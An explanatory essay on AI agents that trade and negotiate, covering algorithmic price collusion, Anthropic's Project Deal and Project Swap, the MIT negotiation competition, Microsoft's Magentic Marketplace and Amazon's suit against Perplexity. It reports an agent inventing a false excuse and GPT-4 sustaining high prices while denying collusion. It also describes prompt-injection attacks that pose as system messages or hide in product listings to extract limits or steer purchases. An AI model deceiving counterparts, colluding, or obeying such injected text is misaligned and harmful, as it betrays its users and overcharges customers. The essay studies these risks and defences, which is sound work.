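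A few agents with high reputations can come to dominate such a market. Unlike a human freelancer, a program can do many jobs at once, so an agent with the best reputation can take every job for which its bid is competitive. Chiu and colleagues studied this with 100 simulated agents that acted at random, rather than with language models. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one agent gets nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.70 when the website offered only one type of job and 0.24 when it offered 64, because agents could then build reputations in different fields. Since the agents had no strategy, the concentration must have come from the market's rules and the agents' capacity for work.

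### What competition law covers

Competition law mostly prohibits agreements between competitors rather than high prices. The emails in the vending simulation would have looked much like evidence of a normal cartel if real firms' agents had exchanged them. But Clark and Ershov conclude that a petrol station would not break the law in most countries by installing pricing software on its own, even if prices rise as a result.

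Recent American cases concern competitors that use the same company's software. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords, and more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 accused it of helping them coordinate. The US Department of Justice also sued in August 2024, alleging that landlords gave RealPage confidential information that it used to recommend rents to their competitors. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would stop the program from using competitors' current confidential data to set rents. RealPage could still train its models on competitors' confidential data that was at least a year old.

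Competitors do not break US federal law just by using the same supplier of pricing software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against customers who had sued a group of Las Vegas hotels, holding that the hotels' agreements to license the same software did not restrain trade.

Two states, California and New York, have passed their own laws. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that at least two firms use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It bars firms from using such a program as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from pressuring others into adopting the prices it recommends. It also makes it harder for defendants to get a lawsuit dismissed early. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only housing. It bars landlords from setting rents with software that recommends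 rents based on data collected from several landlords.

Calvano's two programs would probably fall outside both laws, because each firm ran its own program and the programs shared only visible prices. Some economists have therefore proposed regulating how programs behave. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could ban particular pricing rules, since these are written in a program's code, or test programs in simulated markets before firms use them. Calvano and colleagues point out that a court could order a firm to hand over its program for testing, which is impossible with a human manager.

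A ban on particular rules would be hard to apply to a language model, because its code contains no pricing rule for an inspector to find. Asking the model doesn't help much either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not, although GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiment, so a seller could use such a model in good faith and still overcharge customers.

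Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A firm can test how its own program responds to a competitor's price cut, but the eventual price also depends on the competitor's program, which the firm usually cannot test.

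## Claude agents bargaining for Anthropic's employees

People who send an agent to haggle for them may know much less about how it is doing than a firm that chose its pricing software and can watch its own profits. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, describes a week-long test in December 2025 in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic was both creator and operator, each employee was a user, and every deal was between two Claude agents working for different employees.

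### How the market worked

The experiment had four stages:

1. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave.
2. The answers became the standing instructions for that person's agent.
3. The agents met in a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system. The channel called on them in random order, and an agent could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal.
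4. Participants brought in the goods and exchanged them.

Each participant had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned from sales and minus what it had spent. No one could approve or reject a deal, or advise an agent while it was bargaining. Anthropic stresses that it does not recommend using agents this way outside an experiment.

The agents bargained in ordinary language, with no set procedure for making offers. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Since every deal has two parties, the average participant took part in between five and six deals.

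Some of the deals were odd. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste well, but he would probably not have bought a second one himself. Two other agents arranged for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, and one of them made up an excuse for its slow replies, saying it had just moved house. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a person chatting online. The excuse was harmless, but an agent that made up facts about a second-hand car would do harm.

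Alongside the real market, Anthropic secretly ran three more with the same people and goods. In two of the four markets, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Random assignment makes the models easier to compare, because people who choose a better model might also own better things to sell. Participants could watch one market of each kind on Slack, but they did not know which one was real or how the two differed.

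### What the stronger model was worth

An employee named Celine wanted to sell a folding bicycle that was about ten years old and needed repairs. Rowan wanted a bicycle of any kind, and had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. In a negotiation between two Opus agents, Rowan's agent began by saying it could spend up to $100, which a careful buyer would keep private. Celine's agent asked for about $75. Rowan's agent pointed out the bicycle's faults and offered $55, and they settled on $65. When a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer in another market, it got only $38.

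The weaker agent would have cost Celine $27, and Rowan would have saved the same amount. Most of the differences were much smaller. Opus agents sold 44 items in one mixed market that Haiku agents sold in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. The largest gaps seem to have come partly from the opening price. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35.

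A simple comparison of sellers does not account for the buyer's agent, which also affects the price. Anthropic therefore ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates several influences at once, on all 782 deals from the four markets. The estimates relied on the 161 items that sold at least twice, so each item was compared only with itself. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are not trivial, since the average price was $20.05 and half the items sold for $12 or less.

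If the two effects simply add up, they give the following prices for an item that would sell for $20 between two Haiku agents:

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $20.00 |
| Opus | Haiku | $22.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | $17.55 |
| Opus | Opus | $20.23 |

When both sides have the stronger model, the price is almost the same as when neither has it. If Opus costs more to run, each side has a reason to pay for it, but the advantages cancel out once both do. Trading firms face the same problem when they all buy faster network connections.

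A stronger agent could still be worth its cost to everyone if it found good deals that a weaker one would miss. The same participants completed 2.07 more deals on average with Opus than with Haiku, a large difference given that most people made five or six. But Haiku users in the same market might otherwise have made some of those extra deals. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199. The comparison is rough because one of those three was also all Opus, but it shows no sign that better agents increased the total number of deals.

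The price estimates are also imprecise. The data are reasonably consistent with a true advantage for Opus sellers of anywhere from about 30 cents to $5. Items listed by Opus agents were about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Anthropic adds that the regression may overstate the effect on prices if Opus agents were better at spotting promising deals.

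Anthropic also reports that items sold for an average of $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the effect that the regression attributes to the buyer's model. The two averages probably differ partly because they cover different goods, so the regression is the better guide to that effect.

### Why the users did not notice

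Before revealing which of the four markets was real, Anthropic showed participants their purchases and sales in each and asked them to rank the four results. Twenty-eight participants had been represented by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 35% of the time.

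Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06, both almost exactly in the middle. Satisfaction, also rated on a seven-point scale, was about 0.2 points higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be chance.

The physicist Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how groups of AI agents form shared conventions, explains this in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026) by saying that participants could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That would be true in an ordinary market, where Celine sells her bicycle once. But it can't be the whole explanation here, because the survey showed people their results from the other markets.

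A better explanation may be that people cared more about what they bought and sold than about a difference of two or three dollars. Someone who badly wants a snowboard will probably prefer the market where their agent found one, even if they paid slightly more. Used goods also have no standard price, so $18 and $20 for the same old lamp can both seem fair.

The survey was also too small to show that nobody noticed. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer their Opus results for the usual statistical test to rule out chance. If the two ends of the fairness scale stood for the buyer and the seller, Haiku users who sold too cheaply would also pull the average one way and those who paid too much would pull it the other, leaving it close to 4. Project Deal therefore found a measurable disadvantage and no evidence that the losers noticed it, but it did not show that they were unaware.

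Even so, Anthropic's concern about real markets seems justified. The company could detect the difference only because it ran the same market several times with different models, which an ordinary user cannot do. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), who study the economics of AI agents, expect demand to depend partly on the agents' quality and on how users weigh better decisions against saved effort. If users can't judge quality, they will probably choose an agent for its price, convenience or pleasant manner. An operator could then save money by switching them to a weaker model and receive few complaints.

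### Telling an agent to be ruthless

Participants could also try to gain an advantage through their instructions. One of them, Brian, wanted his agent to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Another, Mark, was trading with colleagues and wanted to come across as nice rather than as a haggler.

The aggressive instructions made little difference. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Adjusting for this reduced the gain to about $1, which could have been chance. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell, and buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay less.

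The experiment is an informal version of Hadfield and Koh's preference selection game, in which people choose their agents' goals and the agents then bargain. It is not a good test of strategic delegation, because agents could not read their opponents' instructions. Participants also chose their own instructions instead of being randomly assigned them, and Claude decided which ones counted as aggressive. Anthropic acknowledges a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that the way people instruct their agents does affect the results.

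Anthropic's second experiment, described in *Project Swap* (September 2026), was a book exchange among employees in six offices. Each employee brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their reading, and sent an agent to trade with other people's agents. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French press account from Clubic, puts the number of participants at 201. Anthropic told half of the agents to be "ruthless", while the other half also had to try to make sure everyone went home with a book.

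Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and scored the results from 0 to 1. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher. Running an agent on Opus rather than Haiku raised its score by 0.12, six times as much. Clubic reports that the cooperative agents accepted a book they had ranked lower twice as often as the ruthless ones did, but that this left their users only slightly worse off on average.

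These scores measure success by Claude's own ranking of the books for each user, which was often wrong. To check how well the agents understood their users, Anthropic had participants rank ten books themselves. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But when an agent trades one book for another it ranks higher, its user may well prefer the original. The real benefit of a stronger model was therefore probably smaller than 0.12 suggests.

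Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the exchange fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their users. Users may therefore gain more from a longer initial interview than from asking for a tougher negotiator. Toughness may even hurt their results, since warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones in a much larger competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to Realtid.

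### Who gets the better agent

Negotiating agents could reduce inequality. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who analysed more than 180,000 negotiations from the MIT competition, says the agents could help people who never had the time or money to hire a negotiator. But she warns that if the best agents are available mainly to the wealthy, they will strengthen the advantages those people already have.

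Some companies already charge for stronger agents or heavier use. According to Clubic, OpenAI limits its "dots", personal agents that run on its GPT-6 Astra model, to subscribers on two paid ChatGPT plans. Meta offers its Muse agents free up to a limit and charges a subscription beyond it. In the United States, personal agents already negotiate their users' bills with companies' customer service.

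The $2.45 that an Opus buyer saved was about 12% of the average price in Project Deal. The same percentage of a $1,500 monthly rent would be about $180, but there is no good reason to assume that a tenant would save that much, since landlords know the market better than someone selling unwanted belongings, and tenants can compare advertised rents. Even a much smaller percentage would matter when people negotiate rent or pay, though, because the result lasts for months or years.

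Participants in Project Deal all started with $100 and traded under the same rules, but those with the stronger model still did better, so giving everyone equal money and the same rules would not solve this problem. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and consider auctions as a way to distribute resources fairly. An auction would reduce haggling, but an agent would still have to work out what its user wanted and how much to bid.

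People without an agent may do worse still. Baronchelli cites an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which assistants built on language models chose between similar products or academic papers. The assistants favoured items described by a language model over items described by a person, and more strongly than human judges did. If such assistants screen offers for buyers, a seller who writes their own description could lose the sale before any bargaining begins.

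### Colleagues, small sums and one company's models

Project Deal's participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and most of them would probably rather lose a few dollars than annoy a coworker. They traded things they no longer wanted and spent money from their employer. Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive, and it notes that businesses would give their agents very different incentives. A landlord's agent, for instance, would have more reason to exploit a tenant's weak agent.

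No one lost money because of Haiku, since the real market used only Opus. The markets that mixed the two models were simulations, and participants who rated those deals knew the deals might not be real. Someone who had handed over a bicycle for $38 might have looked at the price more carefully.

All the agents ran on Claude models, so the results don't show what happens when different companies' agents bargain with each other. Two copies of a model may share tendencies, such as splitting the difference, that another company's model lacks. Anthropic also used Claude to interview the participants, bargain for them and sort the instructions. It has a commercial interest in the finding that its more powerful model gets better deals, although it also published the less flattering finding that customers may not notice when they have a weak one. Anthropic notes that its results are similar to those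 of a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues on how model size affects negotiation. This similarity supports the general pattern, but not the dollar size of the effect.

Forty-six percent of the participants said they would pay for such a service. Employees of an AI company are probably keener on the idea than most people.

### How loyal should an agent be?

An agent in a negotiation has to decide how hard to push for its user and how much to consider the person on the other side. On 18 October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how they represent clients while respecting fair outcomes. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

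According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which summarises the report, Anthropic is working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users want different things. The norms would cover how often an agent should consult its user and how far it should trust other agents.

Lawyers are an imperfect model for these agents because a law firm would normally refuse to represent both sides of a dispute, and Anthropic's models did so in every Project Deal negotiation. Celine wanted a high price for the bicycle and Rowan wanted a low one, so any norm that moved the price would have favoured one Anthropic user over another. With a norm of complete loyalty to each agent's own user, Anthropic would not have to choose between them, but the richer or better-informed user would gain from having the stronger agent.

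A more cooperative norm would be easier to defend if every company adopted it, because each user would give up a little when negotiating and benefit from the restraint of others. If only Anthropic adopted it, its users would lose out whenever they met a less scrupulous company's agent, and some might switch to that company. The book exchange suggests that these losses could be small, at least among friendly colleagues.

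Anthropic has also considered having users sign a document stating the agent's task and rules. Clubic compares this to the mandate in French law, in which one person authorises another to act for them within fixed limits. The Civil Code has regulated mandates since 1804, but an AI agent is not a legal person. Who pays when an agent exceeds its limits is a separate question.

A signed mandate could also affect the bargaining. If the seller's agent can verify that the buyer's agent may spend at most $50, the limit works like the one in Schelling's house example, and the seller has to accept $50 or lose the sale. But if the seller's agent can see in the mandate that the buyer would really pay $100, the seller has little reason to accept less. Users would therefore want to control which parts of the mandate the other side could see, and some would be tempted to sign a lower limit than their real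 one.

A similar trade-off applies to how often an agent consults its user. An agent that checks with its user is less likely to buy a second snowboard, and it can ask for missing information. But if the other side knows the user can change the limit at any time, it has less reason to take the limit seriously. Constant questions would also take up the time the agent is supposed to save.

Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers compare these agents to American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients and pass a licensing exam. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. That test would address the main weakness of the book exchange. A certificate might help users who cannot tell a strong agent from a weak one, provided that it covers the model that does the bargaining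 and the operator cannot replace that model afterwards.

For now, the companies that build the agents largely write these rules themselves. In July 2026, France's competition authority called for open standards in commerce between agents, so that no dominant company could set the terms alone. Baronchelli argues that even a user who authorises each deal may have no say in the prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of them. Celine might tell her agent to accept the going rate for an old bicycle, but that rate would depend on what other people's agents had agreed.

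Anthropic is also considering how to make an agent suspicious enough of its opponents without making it "paranoid", according to Realtid. An agent that distrusts every message will turn down good deals, while one that is too trusting may reveal its user's private information in response to a prompt injection, as happened in the MIT competition.

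## Agents that manipulate or shut out rival agents

An agent can win by making a better offer or by interfering with the agent on the other side. It may trick that agent into revealing its user's secrets, or exploit a flaw in how that agent chooses between offers. A company that owns a marketplace can also try to keep other companies' agents out.

### Warm and ruthless agents at MIT

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition that MIT held online in February 2025. Participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Differences in the results therefore came from the instructions, not from differences in model strength like those in Project Deal.

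The competition attracted 278 people, of whom 254 entered the preliminary round and 197 the final. Almost a third had considerable or extensive negotiating experience, and about a fifth had no background in computer science. They practised on the sale of a used lamp. Their agents then negotiated the price of a used table in the preliminary round, and the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job in the final. The total of 180,098 negotiations is consistent with every agent meeting every other agent in both roles.

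Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents on four measures:

- **Value claimed** was what the agent won for its own side. For the chair, this was the difference between the agreed price and the price that a used furniture shop would have given or charged.
- **Value created** was the two sides' combined points. It applied only to the rental and the job, where each side could give way on issues it cared less about.
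- **Subjective value** was the other agent's rating of the outcome, the process, its fairness and the relationship.
- **Efficiency** was the number of messages the agents needed to reach a deal.

Vaccaro told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many participants expected a ruthless agent to do best. To test this, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. Warm agents reached deals more often and, in the rental and job negotiations, earned more points overall. But when they reached a deal, they earned fewer points from it than colder agents did.

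Both can be true because of how the agents were scored. An agent that failed to reach a deal over the rental or the job still got 500 points out of a possible 3,500. A warm agent that made a deal nine times out of ten and earned 1,500 points per deal would average 1,400 points. A ruthless agent that made a deal six times out of ten and earned 1,800 points per deal would average 1,280.

One entry, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to win by ruthless tactics with no regard for fairness. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to win much. "Therapist 2.0" did better. Its creator told it to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal.

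The organisers had told every agent that it could walk away. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. A tenant who urgently needs a home may have to put up with a landlord's ruthless agent. The study also doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results, because participants wrote their own instructions, and those who asked for a warm agent may have written better instructions in other ways.

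### Drawing out an opponent's secrets

Another entry, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection against its opponents. It sent them a message that looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation, and many responded by revealing what they were willing to accept. If an opponent later offered worse terms than those it had revealed, Inject+Voss pressed it to reconsider.

A person would probably see that such a request was improper. A language model is easier to fool because its owner's instructions and its opponent's messages both reach it as text, and it may follow an instruction from its opponent.

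Knowing an opponent's limit is valuable in a negotiation. Suppose a seller would accept any price above $40 for a chair and a buyer would pay up to $60. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near $50. A buyer that learns the seller's limit can offer $41 and refuse to go higher, and the seller's user gets about $9 less without knowing why.

Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but opposing agents' ratings put it in the bottom 12% for subjective value. The organisers counted those ratings, which lowered its overall ranking. In a one-off sale between strangers, an agent would face no penalty for leaving its opponent unhappy. Bad ratings would matter more in a market where agents met repeatedly or had public reputations, but the competition tested only single encounters.

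The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied on preparing for negotiations by working through its goals, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. Its instructions included safeguards to keep opponents from seeing this reasoning. It created more joint value than almost any other agent, and its opponents gave it the second-highest rating, so an agent could do very well without tricking anyone.

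Hiding one's limit is a normal part of bargaining. The organisers of ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, an academic competition, reward agents partly for how well they mislead their opponents. An agent facing a bluff may end up with a false belief, but it still pursues its own user's goal, whereas prompt injection makes it follow its opponent's instructions.

One defence would be to keep the limit from the model that talks to the opponent. A separate program could store it and report only whether an offer was acceptable. An owner who expected an attack could also have the agent reveal a false limit. If the attacker believed it, the false limit would work much like the $16,000 in Schelling's house example, and the attack would help its target. Attackers would then have less reason to trust what they extracted.

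GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even by 2025 standards, and the organisers chose it partly because it followed instructions closely. That probably made injection easier, so the result is a poor guide to how often it would work on a newer model.

### Fast sellers and false claims in Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested manipulation on several models in a simulated market. The market had up to 100 customers, each with an assistant agent, and up to 300 businesses, each with a service agent. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The assistants searched for businesses and asked them questions, the service agents made offers, and the assistants chose an offer and paid.

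A customer might want a certain dish at a restaurant with live music. The researchers valued a purchase that fully met the request at twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase at zero. If the dish costs $11 on average, a customer who pays $10 for it at a restaurant with live music gains $12, while one who pays $9 at a restaurant without live music loses $9.

When the researchers gave the assistants the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. The assistants did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the searches returned longer lists. When the lists grew from three results to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better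 than this.

One likely reason is that the assistants took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, although the smallest advantage was 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%), when GPT-4.1 hired contractors.

Accepting the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good. But an assistant with a long list may contact several unsuitable businesses and accept a poor offer before a better one arrives. Sellers would then gain more from answering quickly than from improving their food or lowering their prices. The researchers warn of an arms race for speed, like the one between trading firms. A simple remedy, based on batch auctions, is for the assistant to collect offers for a minute or so and then compare them.

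Bansal and colleagues also tested whether a business could attract customers by manipulating their assistants. They added different kinds of text to its description:

| Tactic | How it worked | Which models it affected |
|---|---|---|
| False authority | Claimed awards and certificates the business did not have | GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B especially |
| False popularity | Invented reviews and customer numbers | GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B especially |
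| Fear | Suggested that competitors were unsafe | Some effect on the weaker models |
| Prompt injection | Posed as an instruction to the assistant, in one version as an emergency warning against competitors | GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often for every payment; Gemini 2.5 Flash in one test |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 was also fairly resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but with the stronger injection, the dishonest restaurant received an average of 1.6 of 3 possible payments. When such a tactic works, the customer may get a worse meal, and honest restaurants lose sales to a competitor that has not improved its offer.

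Newer models have replaced all of those in the study, so its percentages are out of date. The better models resisted manipulation, which suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve. The preference for the first offer may persist, since Sonnet 4.5, which resisted manipulation best, in some cases chose the first offer every time.

The researchers wrote the manipulative text themselves, and neither buyers nor sellers could learn from earlier rounds. The study therefore shows which tactics could work, but not how often real businesses would use them or whether assistants would learn to avoid dishonest sellers.

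Sellers could also exploit hasty assistants without lying to them. *Agentic markets*, a theoretical paper, describes how cheap AI-generated products could crowd a market with near-identical listings aimed at agents that settle for a good-enough option. If five sellers have one listing each and a sixth has 20, an agent that takes the first suitable listing it finds will buy from the sixth seller 80% of the time, assuming all the listings are suitable and appear in random order.

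### Perplexity's shopping agent on Amazon

A company can beat a rival's agent by keeping it out of the market. Bansal and colleagues designed their marketplace so that any agent could find and contact any other. Amazon, however, owns its shop and has tried to exclude an agent made by Perplexity, an AI company best known for its search engine.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. The court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) describes how it works:

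1. The user asks the assistant to find an item on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 after telling it to stop. It accused the company of covertly entering customers' private accounts and creating security risks, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024, then resumed it and disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon also accused Perplexity's Comet browser of breaking Amazon's terms of service and making shopping on its site worse, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder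 to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to stop Amazon's customers from using Comet, and said people have a right to choose their own AI. It argues that Amazon's real objection is that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the advertising on its site.

Amazon has a commercial reason to keep outside shopping agents out. Sellers pay to advertise to people browsing its shop, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product makes those advertisements less valuable. If Amazon could exclude every outside agent, customers could use only its own shopping assistant, Rufus, on its site, and Amazon has little reason to have Rufus send them to a cheaper shop.

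Perplexity has commercial interests too. If it starts charging shops for recommendations, like the retail website in the running-shoes example, its agent may not always put the user first.

Amazon's security complaint also has merit. An agent logged in to a customer's account can spend that customer's money, and it reads product descriptions written by sellers. The simulated restaurants in Magentic Marketplace hid their instructions in such descriptions. If sellers manipulated shopping agents this way, Amazon would have to deal with many of the resulting complaints and refunds, and it can't easily watch for such manipulation if an agent looks like an ordinary browser. But Perplexity has a reason not to identify its agent if Amazon will use that information to block it.

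As a compromise, agents could identify themselves, and shops could exclude them only for specific security failures. But the shop would still judge what counted as a failure, even when it ran a competing assistant.

### What the courts have decided

In March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary ban while the case continues) against Perplexity. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against entering computers without permission. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that her order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required the company to destroy the data the agents had obtained. She delayed the order for seven days to give Perplexity time to appeal.

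The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, soon suspended the ban, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported on 17 March. On 4 August it overturned the ban. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had previously ruled on how this law applies to AI agents.

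The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the assistant shops there. The court decided that the user does, with the assistant's help, so Perplexity probably did not break the law. It reached the same conclusion about a similar California law. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* says the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of both laws.

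The technical details could support either view. The user chooses the task, but Perplexity's servers guide the assistant around the site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on the facts before it, which included an assistant that depends on the user's direction. A court might rule differently if an agent had a standing instruction to restock the kitchen and bought groceries for months without further input from its user.

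Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

In Amazon's case against Perplexity over its AI shopping agent, the appeals court was deciding whether Amazon was likely to win under two computer-crime laws. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic. The court also did not order Amazon to make its site work for outside agents. Amazon could still try to detect and block them, or enforce its terms of service against customers who use them. A shopper might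 then lose an Amazon account because of a dispute between two companies.

Amazon's customers could still be manipulated if Comet were kept out, because Rufus could also be vulnerable to misleading product descriptions. Advertising might also continue if Comet were allowed in, since its assistant works from screenshots that can include advertisements, and some models in Microsoft's study responded to promotional claims. Advertisers may therefore start writing for agents as well as people.

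## Three rival robotaxis on one street in Austin

Robotaxi companies can't keep rivals off public streets the way Amazon can try to keep a rival's shopping agent off its website. On 25 October 2026, robotaxis from three companies got stuck together on a narrow street in Austin, Texas. One was from Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, one was Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, and one was a box-shaped car from Zoox, which Amazon owns. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page lists all three companies' services as deployed. Each company is both creator and operator of its own cars.

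### What the video shows

Passers-by filmed the standoff. World Journal's *誰會讓路？*, a report in a Chinese-language American newspaper, describes the video in the most detail:

1. The Waymo and the Cybercab were heading in the same direction, with parked cars on both sides of the street. The Cybercab was stuck behind one of the parked cars.
2. The Waymo took the middle of the road and met the Zoox coming the other way.
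3. The Zoox reversed a little at a time, until a parked car behind it left no more room.
4. The Waymo kept moving towards the Zoox and stayed close to it, although by then there was enough space to drive past.

The radio station 610 KONA, in *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street*, also reports that the Waymo went around a stopped Cybercab and that a Zoox was then in its way. It adds that a Formula 1 race had brought extra robotaxis onto the streets that weekend. The station is not a careful source, since it spells Waymo "Waymore" and took its description of the car moving "aggressively" from Instagram posts.

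凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a user-uploaded article on a Chinese news portal, says instead that the Cybercab tried to reverse, according to the person filming. World Journal's version is more convincing because it explains where each car stood and why the reversing car had to stop, though both cars may have reversed at some point. Both articles say the Waymo kept advancing.

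The video ends before the street clears. None of these accounts says how long the cars were stuck, whether anyone was inside them, or whether company staff intervened. None quotes Waymo, Tesla or Zoox.

### Was the Waymo competing for the road?

Many viewers thought the Waymo was bullying the Zoox. The two cars needed to drive down the same stretch of road in opposite directions, so whichever one backed up would lose time. A pushy human driver might well follow a retreating car to stop it from coming forward again.

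But the Waymo reportedly had room to drive past. A car trying to save time would have used the gap, so a contest is a poor explanation for the part of the video that looks most aggressive.

An unnamed viewer cited by World Journal suggested that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its rear. This is a reasonable guess, because Zoox's car looks almost the same at both ends and can drive in either direction. When it reversed, it moved away from the Waymo just as a slow car in front would have done. A car following another down a narrow street stays behind it instead of trying to pass, which would explain why the Waymo moved forward and didn't use the gap.

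The main difficulty with this guess is that the Zoox had been coming towards the Waymo before it reversed, so the Waymo's software would have had to change its interpretation of a car it was already tracking. The software may instead have recognised the Zoox correctly and judged the gap too narrow. It is hard to tell from a phone video how much clearance a car has.

Waymo could probably settle the question from its own records, which should show which way its software estimated the Zoox was facing. Without access to those records, a perception or planning error seems a more likely explanation than rivalry. The same error could have happened if Waymo had owned both cars, so if an error was the cause, rivalry did not cause the standoff.

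Waymo and Zoox compete for passengers, but that doesn't mean their cars compete on the road. Waymo gains little from delaying one Zoox for a few minutes, and it hurts Waymo when people share a video of its car driving badly.

### Standoffs between cars from the same company

In Miami Beach, two Waymos blocked each other at an intersection near Fifth Street and Alton Road. Miami New Times describes a 21-second video in which both cars sit still as traffic builds behind one of them. Then one turns right, and people cheer. The newspaper could not establish the date, and Waymo did not immediately reply to its questions.

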